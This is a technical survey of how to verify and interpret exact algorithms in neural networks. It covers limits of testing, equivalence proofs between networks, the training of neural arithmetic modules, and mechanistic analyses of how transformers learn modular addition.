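Language models usually write out their reasoning and reread all of it at each step. Mohsenvand proved that, in general, no finite set of tests can establish that such a model is exact. For any chosen finite set of tests, the proof constructs a small network that passes them all and fails later.

This network keeps track of a state, A or B. Only one kind of event occurs, and it should leave the state unchanged, so a run that starts in A should stay in A forever. The network gives the correct state a score of R. But an attention head adds the following amount to the score of B:

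4Rk/(C + n)

Here n is the number of tokens after the first, k is the number of those that record events, and C is a constant set by the weights. As the run gets longer, about half of the tokens record events, so this amount approaches 2R. Once it exceeds R, the network switches to B and stays there.

A large enough C delays the failure past any chosen step. If the longest test has 100 tokens, C = 305 keeps the added amount below R throughout every test. In a run from A, the amount is 612/613 of R at step 151 and 616/615 of R at step 152, so the first error comes at step 152. This network would fail longer tests, but one with a larger C would pass them. If each step receives only a fixed prompt, the current state, and the new event, the same network makes no errors, however long the run.

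The theorem applies only to tests of inputs and outputs, so it doesn't rule out proofs that use the weights. It doesn't show that ordinary language models contain such an attention head. Mohsenvand also proved that a model stays exact if earlier text shifts each score by at most τ and every margin on the list of views exceeds 2τ. For a model that reads its own earlier steps, someone would have to derive such a bound for texts of every length.

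### What Sketchpad leaves to ordinary code

A few hundred lines of conventional code lay out each problem, select the three cells, write the model's outputs onto the worksheet and move to the next view. The code also controls the main loops for division and square roots, but it doesn't compute any digits.

The Lean theorems assume that this code presents only views from the list and that the pencil-and-paper procedures are correct. Mohsenvand argues for both assumptions but has not proved them in Lean for the actual worksheets. However, the code checks at every step that the view is on the list.

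The check also processed only one view at a time, while in normal use the model processes up to 32 at once, which slightly changes the 16-bit scores. In random batches the largest change was 1.09, which is below 1.51. But Mohsenvand tested only a sample of the possible batches and did not prove a limit for all of them. On a different graphics chip, the software by default rechecks only the 10% of views with the smallest margins.

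The guarantee also doesn't cover turning a question into a calculation. A conversational version of the model set up the wrong calculation for about 7% of new word problems, which Sketchpad then carried out exactly.

Sketchpad's proof uses only a list of correct outputs and their margins, so it does not explain any of the model's weights and would work equally well for any other weights that passed the same check. By contrast, the argument for the column adder uses the numbers 9 and 10 in its formula, so a reader can see what would go wrong if either changed. Sketchpad's proof also differs from those that some researchers have built on explanations of trained networks.

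### Proving that two networks agree

Sometimes the rule is given as a network, such as a hand-set network that someone has already proved correct. The proof must then show that another network gives the same outputs throughout a region of inputs. For example, x + ReLU(y − x) and y + ReLU(x − y) have different weights but agree everywhere, because both equal y when y is at least x and both equal x otherwise.

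This proof has two cases because each ReLU is either on or off. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units, so checking them all becomes infeasible as n grows. A single input is enough to prove that two networks disagree, and *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset* (2026) shows that a disagreement always has a short proof. Agreement is harder to prove. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that deciding it is coNP-hard even for three layers, so there is probably no method that is fast in every case. The paper gives a fast test for networks whose layer widths meet a certain condition and whose weights have no special coincidences. Hand-set weights are likely to violate the second assumption because they contain many zeros and repeated values.

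*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a list of axioms for rewriting networks. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when finitely many rewriting steps turn one into the other. Those steps prove that the networks agree, but finding them can be very hard.

Practical tools often prove only that two outputs differ by less than a chosen error. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared networks with pruned copies, which had some of their weights removed. If each output could lie anywhere between 0 and 100, bounding the two separately would show only that they differ by at most 100. Their tool instead tracks the difference from layer to layer, and this difference stays small when the weights are similar. On networks that classify particle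 jets for CERN, it was typically over 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose tool. The method did not help prove that two classifiers always choose the same class.

A good certificate lets someone else check the result without trusting the tool. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives a small example, the claim that

ReLU(x₁ − ¾) + ReLU(x₂ − ¾) ≤ ½

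whenever both inputs lie between 0 and 1. On this range, ReLU(x − ¾) is never greater than x/4. The left side is therefore at most (x₁ + x₂)/4, which is at most ½. The certificate consists of such inequalities with exact fractions, and a simple program can check them. Similar inequalities can limit the difference between two networks.

Language models can now write checkable proofs that some constructed networks agree. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of disguised networks, each with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each pair, Astra had to supply either a proof that the networks agreed, which a program could check, or an input on which they differed. It succeeded in all 15 scored cases. To prove agreement, it simplified each unit's formula without rounding and combined units whose formulas matched, which left both networks with the same output formula. A program had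 built these networks, so they contained regularities that a trained network may lack.

Most of these methods use exact arithmetic, and accounting for rounding makes the problem even harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that analyse a network's program code, including its rounding. The tools did well on single layers and functions but solved less than 10% of the problems involving whole networks. Networks of 64 to 512 units were at the limit of what they could handle.

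Equivalence proofs can cover much larger models when both programs use the same weights. The tool in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) proves that two implementations of one model compute the same function. It took 11 seconds for a GPT-2 model with 70 million parameters and about 6 minutes for a Mistral model with 12 billion. Such a proof can show that a rewritten program still runs the model correctly, but it can't show that two different sets of weights express the same rule.

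## Whether training finds the exact weights

To make a neural multiplication unit (NMU) multiply the first and third of three inputs, a person sets its weights to (1, 0, 1). Suppose training ends at (0.98, 0.02, 0.98) instead. For inputs of 3, 5 and 7, the unit's factors are 2.96, 1.08 and 6.88, and their product is about 21.99, close to the correct 21. For inputs of 300, 500 and 700, the factors are 294.02, 10.98 and 686.02, and their product is about 2.2 million, while the correct answer is 210,000. Most of the error comes from the second input, whose factor should be 1 but is almost 11.

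Schlör and colleagues measured a more extreme case when they trained their improved NALU, the iNALU, on sums. After ten passes through the training data, the loss was 0.0006 on inputs within the training range and 446 billion on inputs outside it. They then added a penalty that pushes the weights towards discrete values, and after five more passes both losses were below 0.0000000001. Without the penalty, five more passes made the loss seven times smaller within the training range but almost 2,000 times larger outside it. A falling training loss therefore doesn't show that the weights are getting closer to the exact ones.

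### How researchers measure success

Madsen and Johansen count a training run as successful if the module is nearly perfect outside its training range. They set the threshold at the mean squared error of a model whose weights are off by 0.00001, which allows for little more than rounding. In the version of this test that Mistry and colleagues use, such a model's output for inputs of 30 and 30 is off by 0.0006 for addition and 0.018 for multiplication.

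Training starts from random weights, so researchers repeat it with different random seeds and report the share of runs that succeed. If all 25 of 25 runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 87% to 100%.

A third measure, the sparsity error, is the largest distance between any weight and its nearest discrete value. A weight of 0.7, for example, is 0.3 away from 1. The near miss above has a sparsity error of 0.02. A low sparsity error doesn't mean the weights are right. If the NMU had learned (1, 1, 0), its sparsity error would be zero, but it would multiply the wrong inputs.

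A network can also succeed without discrete weights. In one of Madsen and Johansen's tests, two-layer networks had to add up two overlapping groups chosen from 100 inputs, then add the two totals. A plain linear network succeeded from all 100 random starts, but its average sparsity error was 0.25. Much like the linear networks that learned the identity function, it had learned the right sum using weights that don't individually stand for operations. The neural addition unit (NAU) also succeeded every time, with an average sparsity error of 0.00003.

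### Results for the four operations

Mistry and colleagues tested whether single modules could learn to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers. They used nine training ranges, which varied in width and included positive ranges, negative ranges and one from −2 to 2. They trained each combination of module, operation and range 25 times, for 50,000 iterations of 128 examples each. They then tested the modules on numbers outside the training range, such as 2 to 6 for a module trained on 1 to 2.

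The table gives each module's average success rate over the nine ranges, followed by the number of ranges on which all 25 runs succeeded.

| Module | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 46% (0) | 14% (0) | 24% (0) | 0% (0) |
| G-NALU | 5% (0) | 3% (0) | 7% (0) | 0% (0) |
| iNALU | 100% (9) | 88% (7) | 66% (5) | 36% (3) |
| NAU | 100% (9) | 100% (9) | Not tested | Not tested |
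| NMU | Not tested | Not tested | 94% (7) | Not tested |
| NPU | Not tested | Not tested | 29% (1) | 23% (1) |
| RealNPU | Not tested | Not tested | 26% (1) | 38% (1) |

The NAU typically reached the threshold after about 5,000 iterations and the iNALU after about 16,000. The NALU succeeded in 80% of runs on numbers from 1 to 2, but its input-dependent gate caused it to fail in every run on numbers from −2 to 2.

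Subtraction was harder for every module except the NAU, which still needed more than twice as many iterations on numbers from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1. The iNALU's success rate fell to 56% on the first range and 40% on the second.

In multiplication, the NMU succeeded in every run on seven ranges, but in only 68% of runs on numbers from −1.2 to −1.1 and 80% on numbers from −2 to −1. The neural power unit (NPU) can represent products of negative numbers, yet it failed every run on the four negative ranges. On the mixed range it succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 8% for the RealNPU, which has no imaginary weights. The correct imaginary weights for multiplication are zero, so including them apparently helped training find the solution.

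No module learned division on all nine ranges, and none succeeded even once on the range from −2 to 2. The iNALU learned it reliably on three narrow positive ranges, and the two power units only on the range from 1 to 2.

Addition and subtraction also became unreliable when the module had to pick out the relevant inputs. With eight irrelevant inputs, the NAU failed to learn addition on the ranges from 1.1 to 1.2 and from −1.2 to −1.1, and the iNALU failed on several more ranges. With 98 irrelevant inputs, the NAU failed to learn subtraction on the same two ranges.

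### Why training settles on the wrong weights

The failures on narrow ranges occur partly because very different weights give almost the same answers there. Suppose an NAU has ten inputs between 1.1 and 1.2 and should add the first two. The correct weights are (1, 1, 0, …, 0), but setting all ten to 0.2 gives an output close to the true sum of about 2.3, with a typical error of only 0.04. On test inputs between 1.2 and 6, the 0.2 weights have a typical error of 1.75. The correct weights have a lower error on the training data, but the difference is so small that it guides the search only weakly. In Madsen and Johansen's two-layer multiplication task, none of the models they tested learned from numbers between 1.1 and 1.2.

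A short calculation suggests why the NMU has trouble with negative numbers just below −1. If both inputs are −1.15, each factor is 1 − 2.15W, which is zero when the weight W is about 0.47. Training starts from weights between 0.25 and 0.75. If both weights start below 0.47, both factors are positive and their product is less than 1, while the true product is about 1.32. Lowering the weights brings the output closer to 1.32, so training moves them to 0, where the output is 1. It gets stuck there because raising either weight slightly makes the output worse. For inputs between −20 and −10, the factor reaches zero at weights below 0.1, lower than any starting weight, and the NMU succeeded every time on that range.

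Gates cause a different kind of failure. Madsen and Johansen observed that the additive and multiplicative parts of a NALU both improve early in training, after which the gate moves towards one of them almost at random. Once the gate excludes the correct part, that part no longer affects the output, so training has no signal to move the gate back. The same problem occurred when they put a gate between an NAU and an NMU. Each output needs its own gate, so if every gate had an even chance of settling correctly, all ten gates in a ten-output network would do so in only one run in 1,024 on average.

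A gate can also settle partway between addition and multiplication, because a mixture of the two may fit the training range well. Schlör and colleagues call this a leaky gate. The mixture produces large errors on inputs outside that range.

Modules that can divide have a further problem near zero. In Madsen and Johansen's four-input example, (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄), if the first layer's weights are 0 and the second layer's are −1, a NALU-style module computes 1/ε², where ε is the small constant in its logarithms. The output is 100 when ε is 0.1 and 100 trillion when ε is 10⁻⁷. Small changes to the weights near this point cause enormous changes in the loss, which can severely disrupt training. Standard initialization makes this problem more likely because it chooses starting weights so that the values passed between layers average zero.

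This affects multiplication too, because a module that can divide may move towards division while learning to multiply. When Madsen and Johansen trained 100 stacks of each kind on the four-input example, 94 of those with an NMU succeeded and 26 of those with a NALU did. On the larger task with 100 inputs, the success rate for multiplication was 98% with the NMU and 0% with the NALU.

### Penalties that favour discrete weights

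Madsen and Johansen also add a penalty to the loss:

R = the average of min(|W|, 1 − |W|) over all weights

Each term is the distance from a weight to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. The near miss (0.98, 0.02, 0.98) has a penalty of 0.02, and (1, 0, 1) has none. Training minimises the prediction error plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The timing matters because the penalty pulls each weight towards the nearest discrete value, even if that value is wrong. A weight of 0.3 moves towards 0 even if it should be 1, and the ten equal weights of 0.2 would all be pushed to 0. Training therefore begins with λ at zero, so that fitting the data can first move each weight to the correct side of 0.5. In the benchmark, λ started to rise at iteration 20,000 and reached its full value at iteration 35,000. Mistry and colleagues suggest checking how far the weights are from their targets before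 the penalty begins, to show whether a later failure came from the search or from the rounding.

The iNALU instead penalizes the parameters from which it computes its weights. The penalty for each parameter u is (20 − |u|)/20 when u is between −20 and 20, and zero otherwise. This pushes u away from zero, so the tanh or sigmoid function applied to it comes very close to one of its limits. The penalty starts only once the prediction loss is low.

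Schlör and colleagues also restart training with new random weights if the loss stops improving. This is practical for a single small module but takes a lot of compute when the module is part of a large network. Restarting also doesn't help if every start fails, as happened when Madsen and Johansen tried 100 starts on numbers between 1.1 and 1.2.

### Later attempts at division

The researchers who ran the benchmark studied division again in *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*. Their most successful module, the neural multiplicative reciprocal unit (NMRU), receives every input x together with its reciprocal 1/x. To divide the first input by the second, it selects x₁ and 1/x₂ and multiplies them. All its weights lie between 0 and 1, so training only has to determine which of these values to include in the product. The module calculates the sign separately.

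With two inputs, the NMRU learned division in every run on all nine ranges. With eight irrelevant inputs added, it succeeded in 91.6% of 225 runs. An improved RealNPU, with limits on its weights and a penalty for non-discrete values, succeeded in 85.3%. A third module, the neural reciprocal unit (NRU), used a weight of −1 for division and also succeeded in every run with two inputs. With ten inputs, it failed every run on the negative ranges.

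These success rates are not comparable with those in the earlier benchmark because the new experiments used a much looser threshold. Success in the new experiments meant a mean squared error below 0.00001. For test numbers between 2 and 6, the earlier formula gives a threshold of about 0.0000000006, about 17,000 times stricter.

Every run of every new module failed when the ten inputs ranged from −50 to 50 or from −100 to 100. Numbers near zero also make the evaluation unreliable, because a module with perfect weights can still have a large test error. For example, the RealNPU's constant ε makes it compute 1/0.0001 as about 9,988 instead of 10,000.

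The NMRU's weights can also be harder to read than necessary. If the module selects both an irrelevant input and its reciprocal, the two cancel, because x · 1/x = 1. The answer is still correct and every weight is still 0 or 1, but a reader has to simplify the formula to see that the input doesn't matter.

*The Domain Mixed Unit* reports a success rate of 100% for all four operations on all nine ranges, including division on numbers from −2 to 2. But the operand weights were fixed by hand, so the unit only had to learn which of two operations to use. When it also had to learn the operand weights, it became much less reliable.

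The total of 900 runs also overstates the evidence, because all 25 seeds behaved alike, leaving in effect 36 different tests, one for each combination of operation and range. The unit also had its own thresholds, based on errors in its two gate values, although Mistry and colleagues advise against thresholds that depend on the module under test. For addition after training on numbers from 10 to 20, the unit's threshold was 0.00027, while the benchmark's formula gives about 0.0000004. The average error across all addition runs was 0.0000033. If that is a mean squared error, like the thresholds, some of these runs would have failed the original benchmark. The same is true of subtraction and division.

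### Starting from exact weights

Deep eml trees returned to their exact weights when training started nearby but almost never found them from random starts. If a suitable algorithm is already known, training can instead start from weights that express it and make only small changes. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, developed this idea for recognising textures.

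Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways a network can follow an algorithm. In generic algorithmic interpretability, the architecture copies the steps of a known algorithm, so the same description applies whatever the weights are. For example, a network modelled on sparse coding, which describes data with a few entries from a dictionary, still does sparse coding after training has changed the dictionary. In specific algorithmic interpretability, a reader can tell from the weight values which algorithm the network runs. The formula of an NMU shows that it multiplies some selection of its inputs, and the weights (1, 0, 1) show that it multiplies the first and the third.

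Ordinary training can turn weights that express a known algorithm into weights that have no clear relation to it, even though the network's architecture hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues call this the algorithmic alignment gap.

The starting algorithm is the scattering transform, which measures the patterns in an image. It compares the image with wavelets, which are small ripples of different sizes and directions, and takes the absolute value of each result. It can repeat these steps with further wavelets, and then it averages the results over an area. Each average describes a property of the texture, such as how much fine vertical striping it contains. Since a texture looks broadly similar throughout, the averages from one image should be enough to distinguish its texture from others.

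A convolutional network can carry out these steps exactly, with the wavelets as its weights. Zhang and colleagues started from this network and trained it with an extra penalty:

λ · (distance between the current weights and the starting weights)²

They also proved a bound on the gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. The bound grows roughly in proportion to R/√M, where R is the greatest distance the weights may move and M is the number of training examples. Halving the permitted distance therefore gives about the same guarantee with a quarter of the examples. They use the bound to justify limiting the distance, but do not calculate it for the finished networks.

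The experiments used four image collections: DTD, EuroSAT, MINC-2500 and SuroTex. With very little training data, the method was more accurate than the same network with random starting weights, the unadjusted scattering transform, and another trainable network based on scattering. With more data, it remained the best or close to it on three of the four. On MINC-2500, whose images are the least like textures, the other scattering-based network overtook it. Networks whose weights had moved less tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

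After training, the filters still looked like wavelets, but the network no longer performed the scattering transform exactly. Zhang and colleagues say only that it "roughly retains" the original interpretation. A small distance between weights does not guarantee similar behaviour on all inputs. The near miss at the start of this section is 0.035 away from (1, 0, 1) by the same measure, but its answer for large inputs is ten times too big. The method suits image classification better than arithmetic, because images have a limited range of values and small errors usually don't change the class.

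### Learning an exact procedure from recorded steps

The arithmetic modules are trained only on inputs and answers. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained their networks on a record of every step that a correct program takes. The program works on an unlimited grid of cells. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. The record includes what the program reads, what it writes and how it moves, but not its internal state, such as whether it is carrying a one, so the network has to learn what to remember.

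Most of the experiments used a new kind of network called a differentiable finite-state transducer, or DFST. It stores its memory as a list of numbers, h, and has a separate matrix for each symbol it can read. When it reads the symbol x, it updates its memory by

new h = A[x] · h

Two other sets of matrices turn the old memory into scores for what to write and where to move, and the network takes the options with the highest scores. In this format, exact weights exist for any program with a fixed number of internal states. For example, the network can track whether a string contains an odd number of 1s by storing (1, 0) for "even" and (0, 1) for "odd". When it reads a 0, it multiplies the memory by the identity matrix, which leaves the memory unchanged. When it reads a 1, it multiplies the memory by a matrix that swaps the two numbers.

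Training produced networks that worked on inputs far longer than the examples.

| Task | Recorded examples | Longest training numbers | Longest test numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 25 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Decimal addition | 250 | 3 digits | 5,000 digits |
| Binary multiplication | 100 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |
| Decimal multiplication | 10,000 | 5 digits | 1,000 digits |

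The best networks passed even the largest tests on all four tasks. Adding two numbers made of 5,000 nines takes about 50 million steps, and the networks got every step right. Another network learned to run other programs written on the grid. It trained on 75 recordings of five programs with inputs of up to five symbols, then handled inputs of 500 symbols, both for those programs and for five it had never seen. But success depended on the training schedule, and longer training did not always help.

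The training examples alone cannot explain this success. Papazov and colleagues constructed faulty programs for binary addition and multiplication that reproduce every possible recording within the training lengths but stop too early on longer numbers. The faulty programs have only slightly more internal states than the correct ones, 14 instead of 11 for addition and 38 instead of 32 for multiplication. Networks more than large enough to hold the faulty programs still usually learned rules that passed the tests on long numbers. The training method apparently tends to produce the general rule, but nobody yet knows why or how reliably.

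Papazov and colleagues also show that no general procedure can take two programs of this kind and find an input length such that, if the programs agree on all inputs up to that length, they must also agree on all longer ones. They therefore extracted an explicit program from each of several trained networks and tried to prove it correct.

One extraction method records the network's memory during many runs and groups memories that are almost the same. Each group becomes a state of the program. If the groups lead to contradictory transitions that merging states can't resolve, the method starts again with a stricter definition of "almost the same".

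The other method uses a version of the DFST in which each column of a matrix contains probabilities. Further training adds the penalty 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …) for each list of probabilities. The penalty is 0.5 for two equal probabilities, 0.18 for 0.9 and 0.1, and zero only if one probability is 1. Choosing the largest probability in each column then gives a definite program. This is a form of snapping, like the last step in training an eml tree. The method has not yet worked for decimal arithmetic, where this version of the network could not fit even small training sets.

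GPT-6 Astra wrote proofs that eight extracted programs are correct for inputs of any length. The proofs cover addition and multiplication in binary and decimal, and the program that runs other programs. The researchers checked the arguments, and a computer checked the finite lists of transitions that the arguments depend on.

The proofs apply to the extracted programs, which may still differ from the trained networks. For the version with probabilities, the network is certain to take the same steps as its extracted program if

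margin > leakage + 2 × rounding error

The margin here is the smallest at any step, and the leakage is the greatest distance between the network's memory and the program's state. This condition has to hold at every step of every run. If one ten-millionth of the memory moved to wrong states at each step and never returned, less than 1% would still be in the right state after 50 million steps. But many transitions send several states to the same one, which can bring the memory back to the right state. Papazov and colleagues support the condition with experiments but have not proved it for all inputs, so only the extracted programs have an unconditional guarantee.

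## Comparing a trained network with a solution derived by hand

Papazov and colleagues extracted programs from trained networks. For some rules, people can instead derive a formula for the weights and then measure how closely trained networks match it. The best-studied case is modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine is two, because 14 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 2. Each input is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, so a computer can check all p² pairs.

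### Adding numbers as angles

The hand-derived solution places the numbers around a circle. A number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where the frequency k is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle before it returns to its start. Adding the angles of a and b gives 2πk(a + b)/p, and passing a full turn has the same effect as subtracting p. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score

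cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine is 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns and smaller otherwise, so the score is 1 only if k(a + b − c) is a multiple of p. If p is prime and k lies between 1 and p − 1, then a + b − c must itself be a multiple of p, which is true only of the correct answer. A single frequency is therefore enough. (If p is not prime, some frequencies fail on their own. With p = 6 and k = 2, for example, c and c + 3 always tie.)

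For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the correct answer is 2, and the scores are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives a fairly high score to a different pair of wrong answers, so adding the frequencies increases the correct answer's lead from 0.38 to 3.5. The gain matters more when p is large, because a single frequency then gives a much smaller lead, only 0.0015 with p = 113.

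### Weights that carry out the formula

A network has to combine the angles using only weighted sums and its nonlinear function. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, derived weights for a network with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each possible value of a and b has its own input, so a person can give each value any weight. A hidden unit with frequency k receives cos x + cos y, and its output weight for candidate c is cos z, where

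x = 2πka/p + φ₁, y = 2πkb/p + φ₂, z = 2πkc/p + φ₃

The constants φ are called phases. Squaring the sum gives

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½cos 2x + ½cos 2y + cos(x − y) + cos(x + y)

Multiplying this by cos z produces nine waves, one of which is ½cos(x + y − z). If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel in this wave, which then equals half the score in the formula. The other eight waves still contain phases. Gromov chose φ₁ and φ₂ at random so that they mostly cancel over many units. His solution is therefore approximate and improves as the network gets wider.

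The unwanted waves can also cancel exactly. Suppose each frequency has seven units, numbered j = 0 to 6, with φ₁ = 2πj/7, φ₂ = 6πj/7 and φ₃ = 8πj/7. The seven phases in each of the eight unwanted waves are evenly spaced around the circle, so the seven copies add to zero. So seven hidden units with one frequency are enough to add modulo any prime, apart from rounding error.

Gromov then trained networks of this kind. Their weights were close to cosines, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ was usually close to 0, as the formula requires. The trained networks reached perfect accuracy at a smaller width than networks built from the formula with random phases, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better.

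Gromov also measured how concentrated each unit's weights are on one frequency, by squaring each frequency's share of the total and adding the squares. A unit with 90% of its total in one frequency and 10% in another scores 0.82. At the end of training, the networks' weights still scored lower than the formula's, and Gromov attributes the gap to noise that more data and training reduce. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) uses the same measure for sums of four numbers modulo 11. The derived weights score exactly 1, and the trained weights became similarly periodic.

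*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) reports a closer match. Tian built exact solutions for similar networks by combining partial ones algebraically, and around 95% of the solutions that gradient descent found had the same form. How well a trained network seems to match a hand-derived solution therefore depends on which solution is chosen for the comparison.

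### How closely a transformer follows the formula

Also in January 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for p = 113, then worked out its method from the weights. The network first memorised the training pairs and only much later began to answer the other pairs correctly, a pattern known as grokking. By the end of training, it used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

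In this network, the attention and hidden layers approximately compute the cosine and sine of each summed angle, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output weights combine these cosines and sines into the score for each c. Nanda and colleagues measured how closely the network fits this description at several points.

| Part of the network | Fit with the formula |
|---|---|
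| Weights from hidden units to scores | Remainder under 0.55% of the matrix's overall size |
| Cosines and sines of the summed angles | 93% to 98% of the variance |
| Final scores | 95% of the variance |
| Single hidden units | For 433 of 512, one frequency explains over 85% of the variance |

The first figure is weaker evidence than the result for the final scores. The formula determines only how those weights vary with c, and the researchers fitted the strength of each wave in each unit to the trained weights. For the final scores, they fitted only five numbers to describe 1.4 million scores.

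The researchers then tested parts of the network by removing them. Removing any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Removing all ten output patterns for these frequencies, a cosine and a sine for each, raised the loss to 5.27, compared with 4.73 for random guessing. But replacing the final scores with the fitted formula reduced the loss from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so the part of the scores that the formula left out was making the predictions slightly worse. Some of that part may be left over from memorisation, which is gradually removed by weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

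### A remainder that does useful work

In other networks the remainder helps. Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that some transformers average the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines and sines. They called this method the "pizza", and the one that Nanda and colleagues had found the "clock". The midpoint of two points on a circle lies in the direction of their average angle or directly opposite, and doubling its angle gives the summed angle in either case. The score becomes

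|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The correct answer still scores highest, but the first factor is small when the two points are almost opposite, because their midpoint is then near the centre. With p = 59 and k = 1, the inputs 30 and 0 give a factor of 0.027.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a network built to use this method and found that the clock formula described its scores better, explaining 98% of their variance compared with 86% for the pizza formula. The reason is a weaker second wave in most hidden units, with twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

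−cos(2πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Its first factor is close to 1 exactly where the pizza factor is close to 0, so it supports the correct answer where the main method is weakest. Someone who compared only the final scores with the two formulas would have chosen the wrong description of how the network works.

Yip and colleagues criticise Gromov's evidence for a similar reason. Showing that each unit's weights have roughly one frequency does not establish that the network combines them according to the formula.

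### Why trained networks differ

By 2025, researchers had described several apparently different solutions to modular addition. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these solutions are all versions of one method. They trained clock and pizza transformers and ordinary networks, with one to four layers. They describe the units in all of these networks with cosines much like Gromov's, including his rule for the phases.

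Units with different frequencies behave alike once the numbers are reordered. For example, with p = 7, a unit might compute cos(2π·3x/7). Counting in fives modulo 7 gives the cycle 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, along which the cosine completes one period. The unit's output is positive for 0 and its two neighbours, 5 and 2, so it indicates roughly where a number lies in this order. A unit with another frequency does the same for a different order, and several such units together narrow the possibilities to one answer. McCracken and colleagues compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders, except that each unit gives only approximate information.

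They also show that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to lead by a good margin grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 113, their formula gives six random frequencies for a lead of more than 0.6 with 95% probability. For a p of about a million, 14 frequencies give a lead of more than 1.4. The number of frequencies that trained networks used also grew logarithmically with p. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, such as Gromov's, are an exception and use all the available frequencies.

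Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, recovered the rotations without assuming a formula. He looked for directions in a network's internal numbers that both vary with the input and affect the output. He calls a set of directions a core if the network still works with only that set and falls to about chance without it. In three transformers trained with p = 53, cores appeared when the networks began to generalise. Schiffman then fitted a matrix describing how the core changes when the answer increases by 1, and found that it consisted largely of rotations. The frequencies differed from run to run, so no single list of them describes every network.

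The description also changed as training continued. Under weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it favours spreading a computation out. If one wave of strength 1 gives the required margin, two equally useful waves of strength ½ give the same margin, but the squares of their strengths add up to only ½, instead of 1. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed small. The growth may depend on the setup, because Nanda and colleagues' network still had only five main frequencies after 40,000 passes with weight decay.

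### Correct answers from approximate parts

The internal parts of Yip and colleagues' networks matched the formula only approximately, but the networks still gave the right answer for all 3,481 pairs, because errors smaller than the margin don't change the answer.

A rough calculation for Nanda and colleagues' network shows how large an error would have to be to change its answer. If the network's five waves had equal strengths of 1, the correct answer would score at least 2.41 higher than any other. The 5% of the variance that the formula misses would then correspond to a typical error of 0.36 in each score, or 0.51 in the difference between two scores. An error in that difference would have to be almost five times its typical size to change even the closest decisions. In an arithmetic module, the output error caused by similar errors in the weights can grow without limit as the inputs grow,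 but this network's inputs never exceed p − 1.

Checking every pair proves that a network computes addition modulo p for that value of p, but a lookup table would pass the same check. A close fit between the network and the formula supports a claim about the network's method and helps explain how it can answer pairs it never saw in training. It doesn't prove that any particular answer is right, because the average error over all pairs can be small even when the error on a few is large. Removing parts tests whether the network depends on the waves in the formula.

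Even all this evidence may not establish which method the network uses. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a network can match a proposed algorithm without running it. They propose comparing two networks with each other instead, by testing whether one network's internal numbers are about as similar to the other's as to those of its own variants. To calibrate the test, they hand-coded six transformers that use different methods to check whether a list contains each of ten numbers once, and made 100 variants of each. Agreement was high between variants of the same method, averaged 0.43 between different methods based on sorting, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting.

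### When the formula fits badly

A poor fit can mean researchers are testing the wrong formula. Gromov's networks also learned modular multiplication, but he could not find a formula for their weights. Later analyses found waves of many frequencies and suggested that networks used a less interpretable method for multiplication than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent disorder comes from listing the numbers in their usual order.

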